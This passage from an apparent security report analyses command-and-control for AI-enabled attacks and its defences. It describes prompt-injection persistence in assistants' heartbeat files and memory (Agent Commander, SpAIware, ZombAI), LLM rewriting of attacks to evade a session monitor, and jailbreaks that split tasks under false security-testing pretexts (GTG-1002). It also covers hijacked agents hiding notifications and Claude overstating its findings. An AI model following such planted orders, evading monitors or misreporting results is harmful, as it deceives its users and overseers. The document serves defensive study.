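A detector can find a control channel only once it is in use. Egress monitoring can stop one from forming if the organisation restricts outgoing traffic rather than just recording it, but many organisations do not restrict it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates a 90 per cent chance that attackers can establish a control channel inside a small or medium-sized firm, because few such firms limit outgoing traffic by destination. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and its range is 80 to 100 per cent.

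A strict set-up starts with a *default-deny* rule, which blocks every outgoing connection except those to an approved list. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on company servers in which an agent can reach only the internal name service, a gateway to its tools, and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model provider. The list has to use host names because their numerical addresses change. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a similar system for healthcare, also mentions the changing addresses and the temporary exceptions developers request when an agent needs a new destination.

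The next step is to send all permitted traffic through a *proxy*, a server that passes on requests and can refuse them. The restriction fails if a program can bypass the proxy. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security rules, a firewall rejects any direct connection from the agent or from programs it starts. The proxy allows 205 domains. Even this list has to include the services that run the models, because the agents could not work without them.

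SesameOp was prepared for a proxy. If its settings did not name one, it used whichever proxy the computer normally used.

A proxy can inspect the content of requests as well as their destinations. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request, examine it and encrypt it again, which works only if the company's computers trust the proxy's certificate. Inspection would have exposed the missing fields in the malware that Akamai found. SesameOp is harder to detect this way because it sent valid requests to a real service and encrypted its results before putting them in a message. Inspection could still have revealed that the program stored unreadable text and never requested a response from a model.

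Inspecting only what a program uploads is risky because a request for a page can also carry stolen data in the page's address, which the receiving server can record. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool that controls where an agent can send information, therefore treats every network request as a possible leak. It checks each request before sending it, and can block requests to public destinations once the agent has handled both confidential data and untrusted text.

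Volume limits restrict how much data can leave, or raise an alarm when traffic departs from its usual level. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, recommends tracking how often an agent calls its tools, how much data it moves and what it costs to run. Volume limits work best against large thefts, but SesameOp's commands and results could be very small, and it compressed the results before sending them.

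The most restrictive option is to allow no outside connections. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for protecting AI models against very capable attackers, prohibits external connections from the network where a developer trains and runs its models. An office can't do this if its agents use a model hosted by a provider.

*Per-process rules* specify which programs may use a destination. The security software company Elastic has a detection rule, *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints*, that raises an alarm when a scripting tool or an unsigned program in certain folders looks up the domain of an AI service. To limit false alarms, the rule ignores browsers and most programs in the standard Windows folders for installed software. That exception could hide a backdoor like SesameOp, which ran inside a legitimate utility. Microsoft's query makes no exceptions,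 but an analyst must decide which programs look out of place. Another Elastic rule, *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain*, covers the opposite case, in which an AI tool that normally contacts its provider connects to an unfamiliar domain.

### Whose account is it?

An AI provider that a company approves also serves millions of other customers, and the attackers may be among them. The company can still check which account each request uses. The attackers stored SesameOp's commands in an account they controlled, so a rule that allowed only the company's own account would have kept SesameOp from retrieving them.

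Some providers support such rules. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* explains how a company's proxy can add a list of approved organisations to every request it sends to Claude. Anthropic then refuses requests from any other organisation's account, including those a program makes with an access key. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the list.

OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a similar list, but has administrators apply it only to chatgpt.com. SesameOp used api.openai.com, so this setting would not have affected it. Administrators must also separately block people from using ChatGPT without logging in, and add the company's certificate to the ChatGPT desktop and mobile apps, which otherwise reject a proxy that decrypts their traffic.

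Another OpenAI setting lets customers restrict their access keys to chosen network addresses. This can prevent a thief from using a stolen key elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using their own key on the company's network. To prevent that, a company could have its proxy replace any key a program supplies with the company's own. SesameOp's requests would then have gone to the company's account, which didn't contain the attacker's commands.

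Account rules are less effective against malware that uses the victim's account. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) describes malware that can fall back on its victims' access keys to query a model. The provider then sees a request from an approved customer, and the company may have to identify it by the program that made it. If attackers hijack the company's own agent, even that check fails, because the company has approved the program, the account and the destination.

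## Agent Commander: hijacked assistants that check in for orders

Security researcher Johann Rehberger built Agent Commander, a server that sends orders to compromised agents. His March 2026 post of the same name, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how hijacked personal assistants contacted the server for tasks and sent back results. The orders are in plain language, which the model in each assistant turns into actions.

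### From a document to a standing order

Rehberger hijacked the assistants OpenClaw, NanoClaw and Kimi Claw. People give such assistants access to email, files and a web browser and leave them running. Each attack began with something the assistant read. Kimi Claw analysed a document at a user's request, NanoClaw visited a website, and OpenClaw processed an email as it arrived, without anyone having to open it.

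An assistant would normally lose the attacker's instructions when the session ended, so the attacker had to make it save them somewhere it would look again. In OpenClaw, this was the heartbeat file, a list of standing tasks that the assistant goes through every 30 minutes by default. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the attacker added a scheduled task instead. From then on, the assistant asked the server for work at intervals, did it and reported back.

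The heartbeat suits an attacker because the user is usually absent when it runs. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that the model handles a background run just as it handles a user's request, except that the harness supplies the prompt. The user may hear about the run only if some condition is met, such as a share price passing a threshold. Rehberger found that the attack could suppress these notifications surprisingly well. Users could read OpenClaw's files themselves, but Zhang and colleagues assume that few do, because people use the assistant through a chat window and the files keep growing.

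Owners sometimes assign a cheaper model to the heartbeat to save money. Rehberger advises running the heartbeat less often instead, because weaker models are easier to fool. NanoClaw did not specify a model by default, so the software underneath fell back to a very old one, which made the attack easy.

The post shows Kimi Claw listing the programs running on its computer, and OpenClaw opening an Outlook inbox, taking a screenshot and uploading it. It mentions more ambitious tasks, such as leaking source code or breaking into neighbouring systems through undiscovered flaws, only as examples of what an operator could ask for.

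The assistants did not always obey. One noticed the backdoor in its heartbeat file while summarising the day's notes. Another eventually ignored the heartbeat instructions, and some followed them only in part. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at catching attacks, but Rehberger found reliable ways past it after some testing. He gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not how often.

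He also expects hijacked agents to check in rarely. The demonstration used regular check-ins, which a defender could look for by their timing, but rare ones would be much harder to find that way. He expects attackers to lose some control, because a model may carry out an order only partly or in an unexpected form.

The operator steers the assistant remotely from one task to the next, but the assistant can do a lot between check-ins. Suppose the operator tells it to watch several companies' websites for changes. The assistant can choose the steps itself, so it may finish the task even if the server is cut off and no further orders arrive.

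### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often divide an intrusion into stages, called a kill chain, so that they can look for places to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues propose seven stages for promptware:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model, either directly or inside an email, web page, document or image.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do things its training or rules should prevent, which is often called jailbreaking.
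3. Reconnaissance: the promptware uses the model to find out what files, tools and services the application can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive the first interaction, in the application's memory or in data it rereads.
5. Command and control (C2): the application fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the promptware spreads to other agents, users or systems.
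7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the result they wanted, such as stolen data, a fraudulent payment or code running on the victim's machine.

Many attacks skip stages, but C2 needs both persistence and a way to fetch untrusted content. Without persistence, the application loses the instruction to check in, and the attacker has to break in again. A saved instruction can still do harm if the application can't fetch anything from outside, but the attacker can't revise it. A web page is the obvious source of new orders, but an inbox would probably work too, since anyone can send an email. Removing an assistant's browser may therefore not be enough to prevent C2.

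Some forms of persistence are more dependable than others. A poisoned document in a company's files is what Brodt and colleagues call retrieval-dependent, because it takes effect only when somebody asks a question that leads the application to retrieve it. A poisoned entry in the memory that ChatGPT adds to every conversation is retrieval-independent, because it takes effect whatever the user asks. OpenClaw's heartbeat file is closer to retrieval-independent, since the assistant reads it on a schedule.

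Two of Rehberger's earlier demonstrations used ChatGPT's memory and differed mainly in what they saved there. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, from September 2024, a web page got ChatGPT's Mac app to save an instruction to send every later conversation to an outside server. This attack was self-contained because it needed no further orders. ZombAI, demonstrated the following month, was remotely steered. Its saved instruction told ChatGPT to keep fetching commands from a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

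In the survey by Brodt and colleagues, the promptware had its own C2 in only two cases, ZombAI and Reprompt. Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot from January 2026, repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server. It persisted only for the session, so C2 can work with short persistence as long as the instruction survives until the next fetch. Agent Commander came after the survey closed and would count as a third case.

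According to the abstract of the February 2026 revision, at least twenty-one of the thirty-six incidents and studies went through four or more stages. The paper's breakdown by year gives twenty-two: none of three in 2023, seven of twelve in 2024, and fifteen of twenty-one from 2025 to January 2026. The paper also gives a figure of fifteen, which probably covers only the last period. No case went through more than five stages.

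Brodt and colleagues interpret these numbers as steady growth in what attacks can do. That is plausible, because agents gained memory and tools over the same years, which gave attackers more to work with. But many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to publish attacks that are more elaborate than earlier ones.

### How easily an agent saves an attacker's text

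Zhang and colleagues tested whether a single email could plant a false memory in an assistant. The attacker could not see the assistant's reaction or try again. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later behaved differently because of it. Across 56 test cases, attacks succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4 per cent against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code kit and running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

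These rates are high for a single email, but the researchers had trained a model specifically to write it. None of the seven older attack methods they tried was reliable. Less capable attackers will probably get worse results until someone releases a comparable tool.

Once a false memory is in place, many agents act on it. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories moved their answers towards the attacker's target in about 55 to 67 per cent of cases. The same agents completed 91 to 97 per cent of their tasks correctly without poisoned memories, so performing well in normal use does not show that an agent can resist poisoning. Poisoned memories from tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user.

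*Bad Memory* (2026) cites a report by the security company Snyk on real attacks in which malicious add-ons in ClawHub, a registry for agent skills, wrote to agents' memory and identity files to persist. These attacks show that attackers want a lasting foothold in agents, but not that they go on to steer the agents with prompts, as Agent Commander does.

### Watching one session or all of them

An attack through memory can take many sessions, each of which may look harmless, so a filter that checks one message or session at a time could miss it. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, built a benchmark to test whether a detector does better with the whole record.

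The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones. Each scenario gives the agent a role, such as customer support, and rules about what it must not do. Half of the harmless scenarios resemble attacks; for example, a long run of routine approvals ends in one more request. All the conversations are synthetic.

Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session separately, and the second read the full log in order. The third read only messages that a simpler program had flagged as unlike normal requests for that role.

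The attacks had two versions. For the harder one, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote each session that the single-session detector had flagged, up to six times, to get it past the detector. It had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions, which left twelve attacks in which the detector flagged no session. The paper also contains the figure fourteen, but its scenario-by-scenario results support twelve.

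| What the detector reads | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The single-session detector caught every original attack, but it also flagged twelve of the 28 harmless scenarios. Surprisingly, reading the full log did not help much against the rewritten attacks. The full-log detector caught five of the twelve that the single-session detector missed, but it missed six that the single-session detector caught. Azarafrooz thinks the harmless sessions obscured the evidence. The logs were short enough for the model to read in full, so a larger context window would not have fixed this.

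One of the five recovered attacks controls a customer-support assistant through persistent memory. It is spread over five of 25 sessions, which cover initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, command and control (C2), and the final action. In the rewritten version, the C2 session looks like a colleague asking for a review of a program that refreshes help-centre content on a timer. The single-session detector flagged none of the 25 sessions, while the other two detectors caught the attack.

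Results differed for the other memory attacks. In a scenario about implanting a memory, one session was still suspicious enough to trigger the single-session detector, but the full-log detector missed the attack. Only the detector given selected messages caught a chain of poisoned memories. A defender who has the resources should probably check sessions both separately and together. The single-session and full-log detectors together caught 19 of the rewritten attacks, as many as the detector given selected messages caught alone.

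The third detector's advantage is uncertain. With only 26 attacks, the 95 per cent interval for its score runs from about 54 to 86 per cent, and the interval for the full-log score runs from about 32 to 68 per cent. The third detector also used a different prompt, which may explain some of the difference. Azarafrooz attributes its success to a limit of fifty stored messages, but each attack scenario contains only 22 to 40 messages, so none reached the limit. Any benefit from selecting messages must have come from leaving out those that looked normal.

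The benchmark's detectors read what users typed to the agent. Agent Commander's orders instead arrived in content the assistant fetched itself, so a log of users' messages alone would not include them.

### When the memory outlives the channel

If a defender blocks Agent Commander's server, the order to check in stays in the heartbeat file, just as the rule about contracts stayed in the office agent's memory. Anything else the assistant saved for the operator stays too. ChatGPT had a similar problem. OpenAI fixed SpAIware in September 2024 by closing the route through which conversations leaked, but Embrace The Red warned that a website or document could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

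Someone else may also gain control of the assistants through the leftover instruction. ForcedLeak, one of the cases in the survey by Brodt and colleagues, showed that an attacker could buy an expired but still approved web domain for $5 and use it to receive stolen customer data. Someone could take over an abandoned control server's address in the same way. Defenders could do this too, and might then order the assistants to delete the instruction, much as they used SUNBURST's own shutdown order. This clean-up would be unreliable if the assistants followed orders only in part.

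Each proposed defence has to deal with what the agent has saved as well as with the command channel. Rehberger recommends integrity monitoring, which records the approved state of files and raises an alarm when they change. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that lack this protection. They keep memory and settings in plain files and never verify them. A malicious add-on can append a section to the memory file, and the agent later treats that section as its own work. Other attacks change a setting so that the agent runs commands without asking.

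Integrity monitoring should work well for settings and the heartbeat file, which change rarely. Memory is harder to monitor because an agent is supposed to change it all the time. An alarm on every new note would be useless, and the agent itself can write a planted note the same way it writes any other.

For memory, where a note came from matters more. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that the main concern is whether an attacker can give an untrusted note the authority of a trusted one. For example, if an agent summarises a stranger's email in its own words, the summary should still count as the stranger's claim. Asking the user to approve each new memory is a simpler safeguard, but users make mistakes, and during a background run there may be no user to ask.

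Other defences act when the agent retrieves a memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) has a second model check each one and discard instructions from untrusted sources. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tried ranking memories by a weighted sum of two scores, one for similarity to the current question and one for trust in the source. With weights $w_s$ and $w_t$, a trusted memory outranks a poisoned one only if

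$$w_s \times (\text{poison's lead in similarity}) < w_t \times (\text{trusted memory's lead in trust}).$$

With the system's default weights, trust could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, while the attacker gained 0.32 by wording the false memory like the expected question. Giving trust more weight would stop this, but the agent could then hardly ever use what it had learned from email or the web, even when it was true. *Utility Under Attack* concludes that this kind of score has no usable setting and suggests reserving some places for trusted memories, an idea it does not test. Ranking would not have helped with OpenClaw's heartbeat file, because the assistant reads the file without searching for it.

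Without prompt logs, cleaning a compromised agent's memory is largely guesswork. A log that covers background runs and fetched content can show when the bad instruction arrived and what the agent saved afterwards. Agents build on their own notes, and Rehberger suspects that the more often an assistant follows the malicious steps, the more it takes them to be what the user wants. Deleting the original instruction might therefore leave several later notes that repeat it.

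Tool limits hold up best against the objection because they apply equally to an order that arrived a minute ago and a rule that has been in memory for months. An assistant that cannot send email cannot leak anything by email, whoever tells it to. Limits on outgoing traffic, like those for SesameOp, help for the same reason. Both measures fit the advice of Brodt and colleagues to assume that attackers will get in and to restrict what they can do next. But these limits make assistants less useful, since people want them for their broad access. Rehberger reports that isolating assistants is still complicated and breaks basic functions. Isolation is also incomplete, because an isolated agent that reads email may pass the attack to the main agent in a summary.

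Credential rotation, which means changing the agent's passwords and access keys, stops an operator from using copies of the old ones. But a hijacked agent still gets the new credentials, because it needs them to do its job. Agents can also leak credentials into their own memory. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security* describes how an agent given a routine request to read a configuration file and save the key findings ends up saving the file's passwords in its notes.

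Rotating credentials first would give new ones to an agent that may still be following the attacker's instructions. It is safer to stop the agent, keep its logs, restore its memory and settings from a copy made before the break-in, and only then issue new credentials and restart it. The owner has to date the break-in correctly to choose the right copy, and loses whatever the agent has legitimately learned since that copy was made. A week without suspicious activity after the restart is weak evidence that the date was right, because a planted memory can lie dormant until a related task brings it back, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes.

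## GTG-1002 and CLOSEDQUORUM: attacks that depend on someone else's model

Agent Commander's operator chose what each hijacked assistant should do next. In other cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers left many or all of those choices to a language model, so they had fewer orders to send and defenders had less control traffic to find. But these attacks needed a working connection to someone else's model, and whoever ran it could read the requests and stop answering them.

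### GTG-1002: people approved, Claude did the work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

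The attackers built a framework in which Claude split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for services or testing a password, and handed them to other instances of Claude. Ordinary software tracked each attack's progress. Most of the hacking tools were freely available programs that professional security testers also use. The attackers put most of their own work into connecting these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to tools.

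Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests. At its peak, the campaign sustained several operations a second, more than anyone could do by typing. The percentages are rough because "tactical work" has no obvious unit. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. In these examples, the human share of the time was between about 1 and 14 per cent.

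The operators still made the larger decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. If they had stopped responding, Claude could have finished its current stage but would then have waited for approval. The campaign was therefore remotely steered, but hours could pass between orders. SUNBURST needed closer steering because its operators had to pick individual files and machines.

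Victims probably could not have found those orders anyway. Claude apparently ran its tools on the attackers' own testing systems, so the approvals and the requests to the model passed between the attackers and Anthropic. Victims would have seen the same kinds of scans, logins and outgoing data as in an ordinary intrusion, but at a faster pace.

Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

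### What closing the accounts achieved

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work. The attackers got round this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the work into small jobs that each looked harmless. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. The company doesn't say which signals its systems picked up or when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the deception worked.

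Even so, Anthropic had a better view of the attacks than any victim, because it could see activity against about 30 organisations and read the operators' instructions to Claude. Each victim could see only what happened on its own network.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Each ban stopped the attackers from using Claude through that account but did not remove their access to networks they had already entered. In the database example, Claude had created a new user account as a way back in. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had handed lasting access to other teams, who might not have needed Claude to use it.

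The attackers probably kept their records too. Claude wrote running notes on the services, credentials and data it found, which let the operators resume work after an interruption. Claude Code normally saves such files on the user's machine. A ban would not delete them there, and another model could have read them. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and it does not report whether the group switched to a competitor's model.

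The public account of GTG-1002 relies largely on Anthropic's own claims. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) relied on the company's investigation for the finding that several break-ins succeeded before the campaign was disrupted, which it included in a letter asking chief executive Dario Amodei to testify. Anthropic named no victims and published no network addresses or file signatures that other defenders could search for. Its description of how the attackers used Claude is probably reliable, because the company had their requests. The attribution to China is harder to assess, because Anthropic published no evidence for it.

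### CLOSEDQUORUM: four models and no operator

CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't need an operator to approve its actions. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes it as a Windows implant for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Once deployed, it queries commercial models for its next step and carries it out, so it needs no further commands from a person and no control server of its own.

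Malware had queried hosted models before. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found a program called LAMEHUG in emails to Ukrainian officials. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) attributes it to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, but Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA had only moderate confidence in that link. LAMEHUG's author chose its tasks in advance and used the model only to write the commands for them. The program sent fixed task descriptions to a Qwen model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran the commands it received to collect details of the infected computer and the names of its documents.

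The CLOSEDQUORUM implant chooses what to do by querying up to four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) one after another. It takes the action with the most votes, and DeepSeek breaks ties. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists several possible actions. "Steal" starts three theft functions at once, "inject" hides malicious code inside another program, and "persist" keeps the implant on the computer. "Move" has no code behind it in the sample Talos analysed.

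Some invented votes show how the rule works:

| DeepSeek | Qwen | Mistral | Gemini | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | Steal | Persist | Persist | Steal, because DeepSeek breaks the tie |
| Steal | Persist | Persist | No answer | Persist, by two votes to one |
| No answer | No answer | Inject | No answer | Inject, on a single vote |
| No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | Wait, then ask again |

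The single-vote result assumes that one answer is enough, which fits Fetterman's explanation that the implant waits if all the models fail. DeepSeek has more influence than the other models because its choice loses only when at least two of them agree on a different option and none chooses the same one as DeepSeek.

Asking four models also helps the implant cope with refusals. Suppose that each model fails to give a usable answer half the time, independently of the others. An implant with one model would get no decision in half of its attempts, while one with four would get none in only

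$$0.5^4 = 0.0625,$$

or about 6 per cent. The real advantage would be smaller, because the models receive similar requests and are likely to refuse for similar reasons. On the other hand, the implant can keep asking, so a refusal may only delay it.

Nobody has shown that CLOSEDQUORUM works against real victims. Talos reconstructed the voting through static analysis, which means reading the program's code without running it, and never saw the whole process run. Development versions show that the developer could insert access keys for the models when building the program. The version in public circulation had only placeholder keys and a dummy webhook, a web address to which a program sends automatic messages. Traces in the program led Talos to the developer's posts, dating back to 2025, on criminal forums about payment-card fraud. The posts suggest a criminal purpose but don't show that the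 program has stolen anything.

Talos found the implant through CAIRN, its project for tracking malware that uses AI. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes CAIRN as an open-source framework, so other defenders can use it to look for similar programs.

It is also unclear how much the models add. They can only choose from a short list of options, so CLOSEDQUORUM cannot improvise as Claude did for GTG-1002. A conventional program could steal the passwords and then arrange to persist, without relying on models that might refuse or access keys it might lose. In this respect, the implant is closer to Stuxnet, whose makers wrote its alternatives in advance, than to an agent that makes new plans.

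### Needing no orders is not independence

CLOSEDQUORUM is self-contained by the test used for the earlier cases, since nobody outside has to send it orders after release, but Fetterman treats the models as its command-and-control (C2) infrastructure. Cutting off its access to the models has much the same effect as cutting off a control server, even though the companies that run them are not steering the implant. Without the models' answers, CLOSEDQUORUM waits and queries them again, just as SUNBURST waited for its operators. Stuxnet, by contrast, could continue its sabotage after losing its servers.

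Like the office agent with a rented model, the implant has to reach a provider's servers for every decision, and the provider can log the request, refuse it or revoke the implant's access.

Logs of requests to a remote model are most useful when the requests contain the attacker's plan. A model must have some information about the aim and the situation to choose a useful next step, so its provider may learn many details of an attack that the victims cannot see. GTG-1002 split the work into harmless-looking jobs, which makes the aim harder to recognise in any one request, but the provider can still examine the account's activity as a whole.

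Revoking an access key is more reliable than relying on the model to refuse, because an attacker can reword a refused request or try again. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* points out that malware with built-in keys becomes fragile if providers revoke them. As with SesameOp, disabling one key affects every copy that relies on it.

Defenders can also search for keys. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search of a year of files on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. A key alone doesn't make a program malicious, so the researchers also looked for built-in prompts and used a language model to help judge whether they were malicious. They found MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware to use a language model.

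Revoking an attacker's access to a model could disrupt the attack more if it has no operator. If a provider closes the attacker's account, the attacker can open another, but copies of the implant already on victims' computers still have the old key. CLOSEDQUORUM's development versions had their keys built in. Unless the implant can fetch new keys, someone would have to install a new version on each computer. An attacker could avoid this by adding an update channel, but defenders could then look for it.

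LAMEHUG may have been harder to cut off. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that nobody has established whether the malware carried a key or registered for one while running. Hugging Face's free tier did not require a credit card. Some other services accept basic requests without an account, so their operators have no account to close and must rely on limiting the number of requests.

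Victims of an implant like CLOSEDQUORUM can also interfere with it, because its requests start on their own computers. Blocking the providers' domains would disrupt legitimate programs too. Talos instead recommends looking for programs that contact several AI services and also either read the Windows process that holds login secrets or hide code in another program, because few legitimate programs do both. If a company approves only one provider, the implant could still get one vote. If the company also allows access to that provider only through the company's own account, as in the defences against SesameOp, the implant would need one of the company's keys.

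### When no single provider can end the attack

All these controls are weaker when an attacker can switch models. CLOSEDQUORUM is built on four models, so losing one or two would not necessarily stop it. Each provider sees only the requests sent to its own model and may not know that the other providers' models are also being used. Shutting it down completely would require all four providers to act, and they are competitors based in different countries.

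Companies do not share this kind of information easily enough. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies the risks of its most advanced models, told US lawmakers that AI companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for reporting new threats. According to Axios, Graham wanted companies to be able to warn one another as well as the government. An account name would not help another provider much, but the prompts and the pattern of requests might.

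When attackers use a stolen key, their requests appear to come from a paying customer, so a provider that shuts off the account also interrupts the customer's own work. The customer can replace the key, but only after someone notices the theft. Attackers may then be able to buy access instead of stealing another key themselves. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a criminal operation that hijacked access to AI services and sold it through a commercial marketplace. Over 40 days, the security company Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions from several groups on a decoy AI service.

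An agent that Symantec reported in October 2026 searches for AI models it can use. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, lists its targets as model servers that companies run themselves and leave open by default, gateways to companies' paid AI accounts, hastily built test systems, and MCP servers. Many AI tools use the same interface as OpenAI's models, so one scanner can find all of them. The owner pays for the computing, and the attackers have no account in their own name for a provider to ban.

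Symantec caught the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the attackers sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to follow them. They told the model to scan for targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. They allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval and gave it about 74 tools. In a set of instructions meant to override its safety training, they described reading secret files as ordinary programming work.

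*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the honeypot did not run the tools. The instructions therefore show what the attackers wanted the agent to do, but not how well it would have done it. A real model might have refused, or lost track of the task long before 100,000 steps. The honeypot also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for settings files. That total measures general interest in exposed AI services and is weak evidence of how active this agent was.

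With Symantec's agent, the attackers' software runs the tools, someone else's model plans the attack, and the victims are elsewhere. A victim may see the attack but not the requests to the model. The model's owner receives those requests, which contain the instructions, but probably isn't reading them. If the owner runs an open model on their own hardware, a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic sees nothing.

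Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, points out that an owner who has left a model server open to the internet is unlikely to be monitoring it, and would see a higher computing load but not the attack causing it. In June 2026, the security company Sysdig watched an unfinished attack tool use an exposed server for about eight and a half hours, then return two days later. The server ran Ollama, a popular program for running models locally that requires no password by default. Researchers have counted roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet.

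Switching models took this tool's operator very little work. The tool requested at least seven models by name from the server, including commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama does not offer. Clark concludes that the operator had simply redirected the tool from paid services to the free server. The model could only propose an attack, and a separate conventional program checked whether the attack had worked, which partly guarded against the kind of false claims that hampered GTG-1002.

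Sysdig saw the tool attack only private practice systems, and Clark leaves open whether its eventual purpose was legitimate. Other attackers have used hijacked models against real organisations. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes someone running Strix, an autonomous security-testing agent, on hijacked AI infrastructure and directing it at a live French shopping site. They told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes another incident, in which someone connected an exposed Ollama server to HexStrike AI, an open-source package of more than 150 security tools. So an attacker may not need to build the model or the software around it.

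Closing an account still puts the attacker at a disadvantage, even if another model is available. Three of the open models that Sysdig's attacker requested had between four and eight billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), and models that small are generally much less capable than the leading commercial ones. An attacker who loses access to Claude might have to use a model that makes more mistakes. A hijacked gateway can reduce this disadvantage because it may give the attacker access to commercial models that its owner pays for.

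The owners of exposed models are best placed to prevent this. Clark recommends keeping model servers off the public internet, requiring a login, and having companies scan their own networks for open servers. 商傳媒's *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Symantec agent, also relays advice to limit outgoing connections from machines that host AI systems. That would help if attackers ran tools on the machine itself, but it might not stop them from using the model, because the server would return each answer over the connection the attackers had opened. Requiring a login would deal with both problems unless the attackers had a stolen password or key.

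MCP servers need particular care because they can connect an AI system to a company's files and databases. An attacker who gets into one may reach the company's data as well as a model. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that by the end of January 2026, searches for MCP servers made up 60 per cent of the attack traffic that Pillar recorded.

Cutting off every model would not undo what the Symantec agent had already done. Cryptocurrency miners can run without a model, and stolen passwords work until their owners change them. The agent's operators could probably also find another exposed model, because its scanning tools are conventional software that works without one. An attacker could avoid borrowing a model by running one on captured machines, but only if those machines were powerful enough.

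## Adaptive computer worms and the cost of running a model locally

Some captured machines are powerful enough for a worm to run a model on them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that plans its attacks with a model anyone can download, so no AI company can stop it by refusing requests or closing an account. They released it only inside a sealed laboratory network and withheld the details someone would need to rebuild it.

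Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, relied on flaws its makers had chosen in advance, so patching those flaws was enough to stop it. The laboratory worm examines each machine it finds, works out an attack for that machine, and tries something else if the attack fails.

### How far the worm spread

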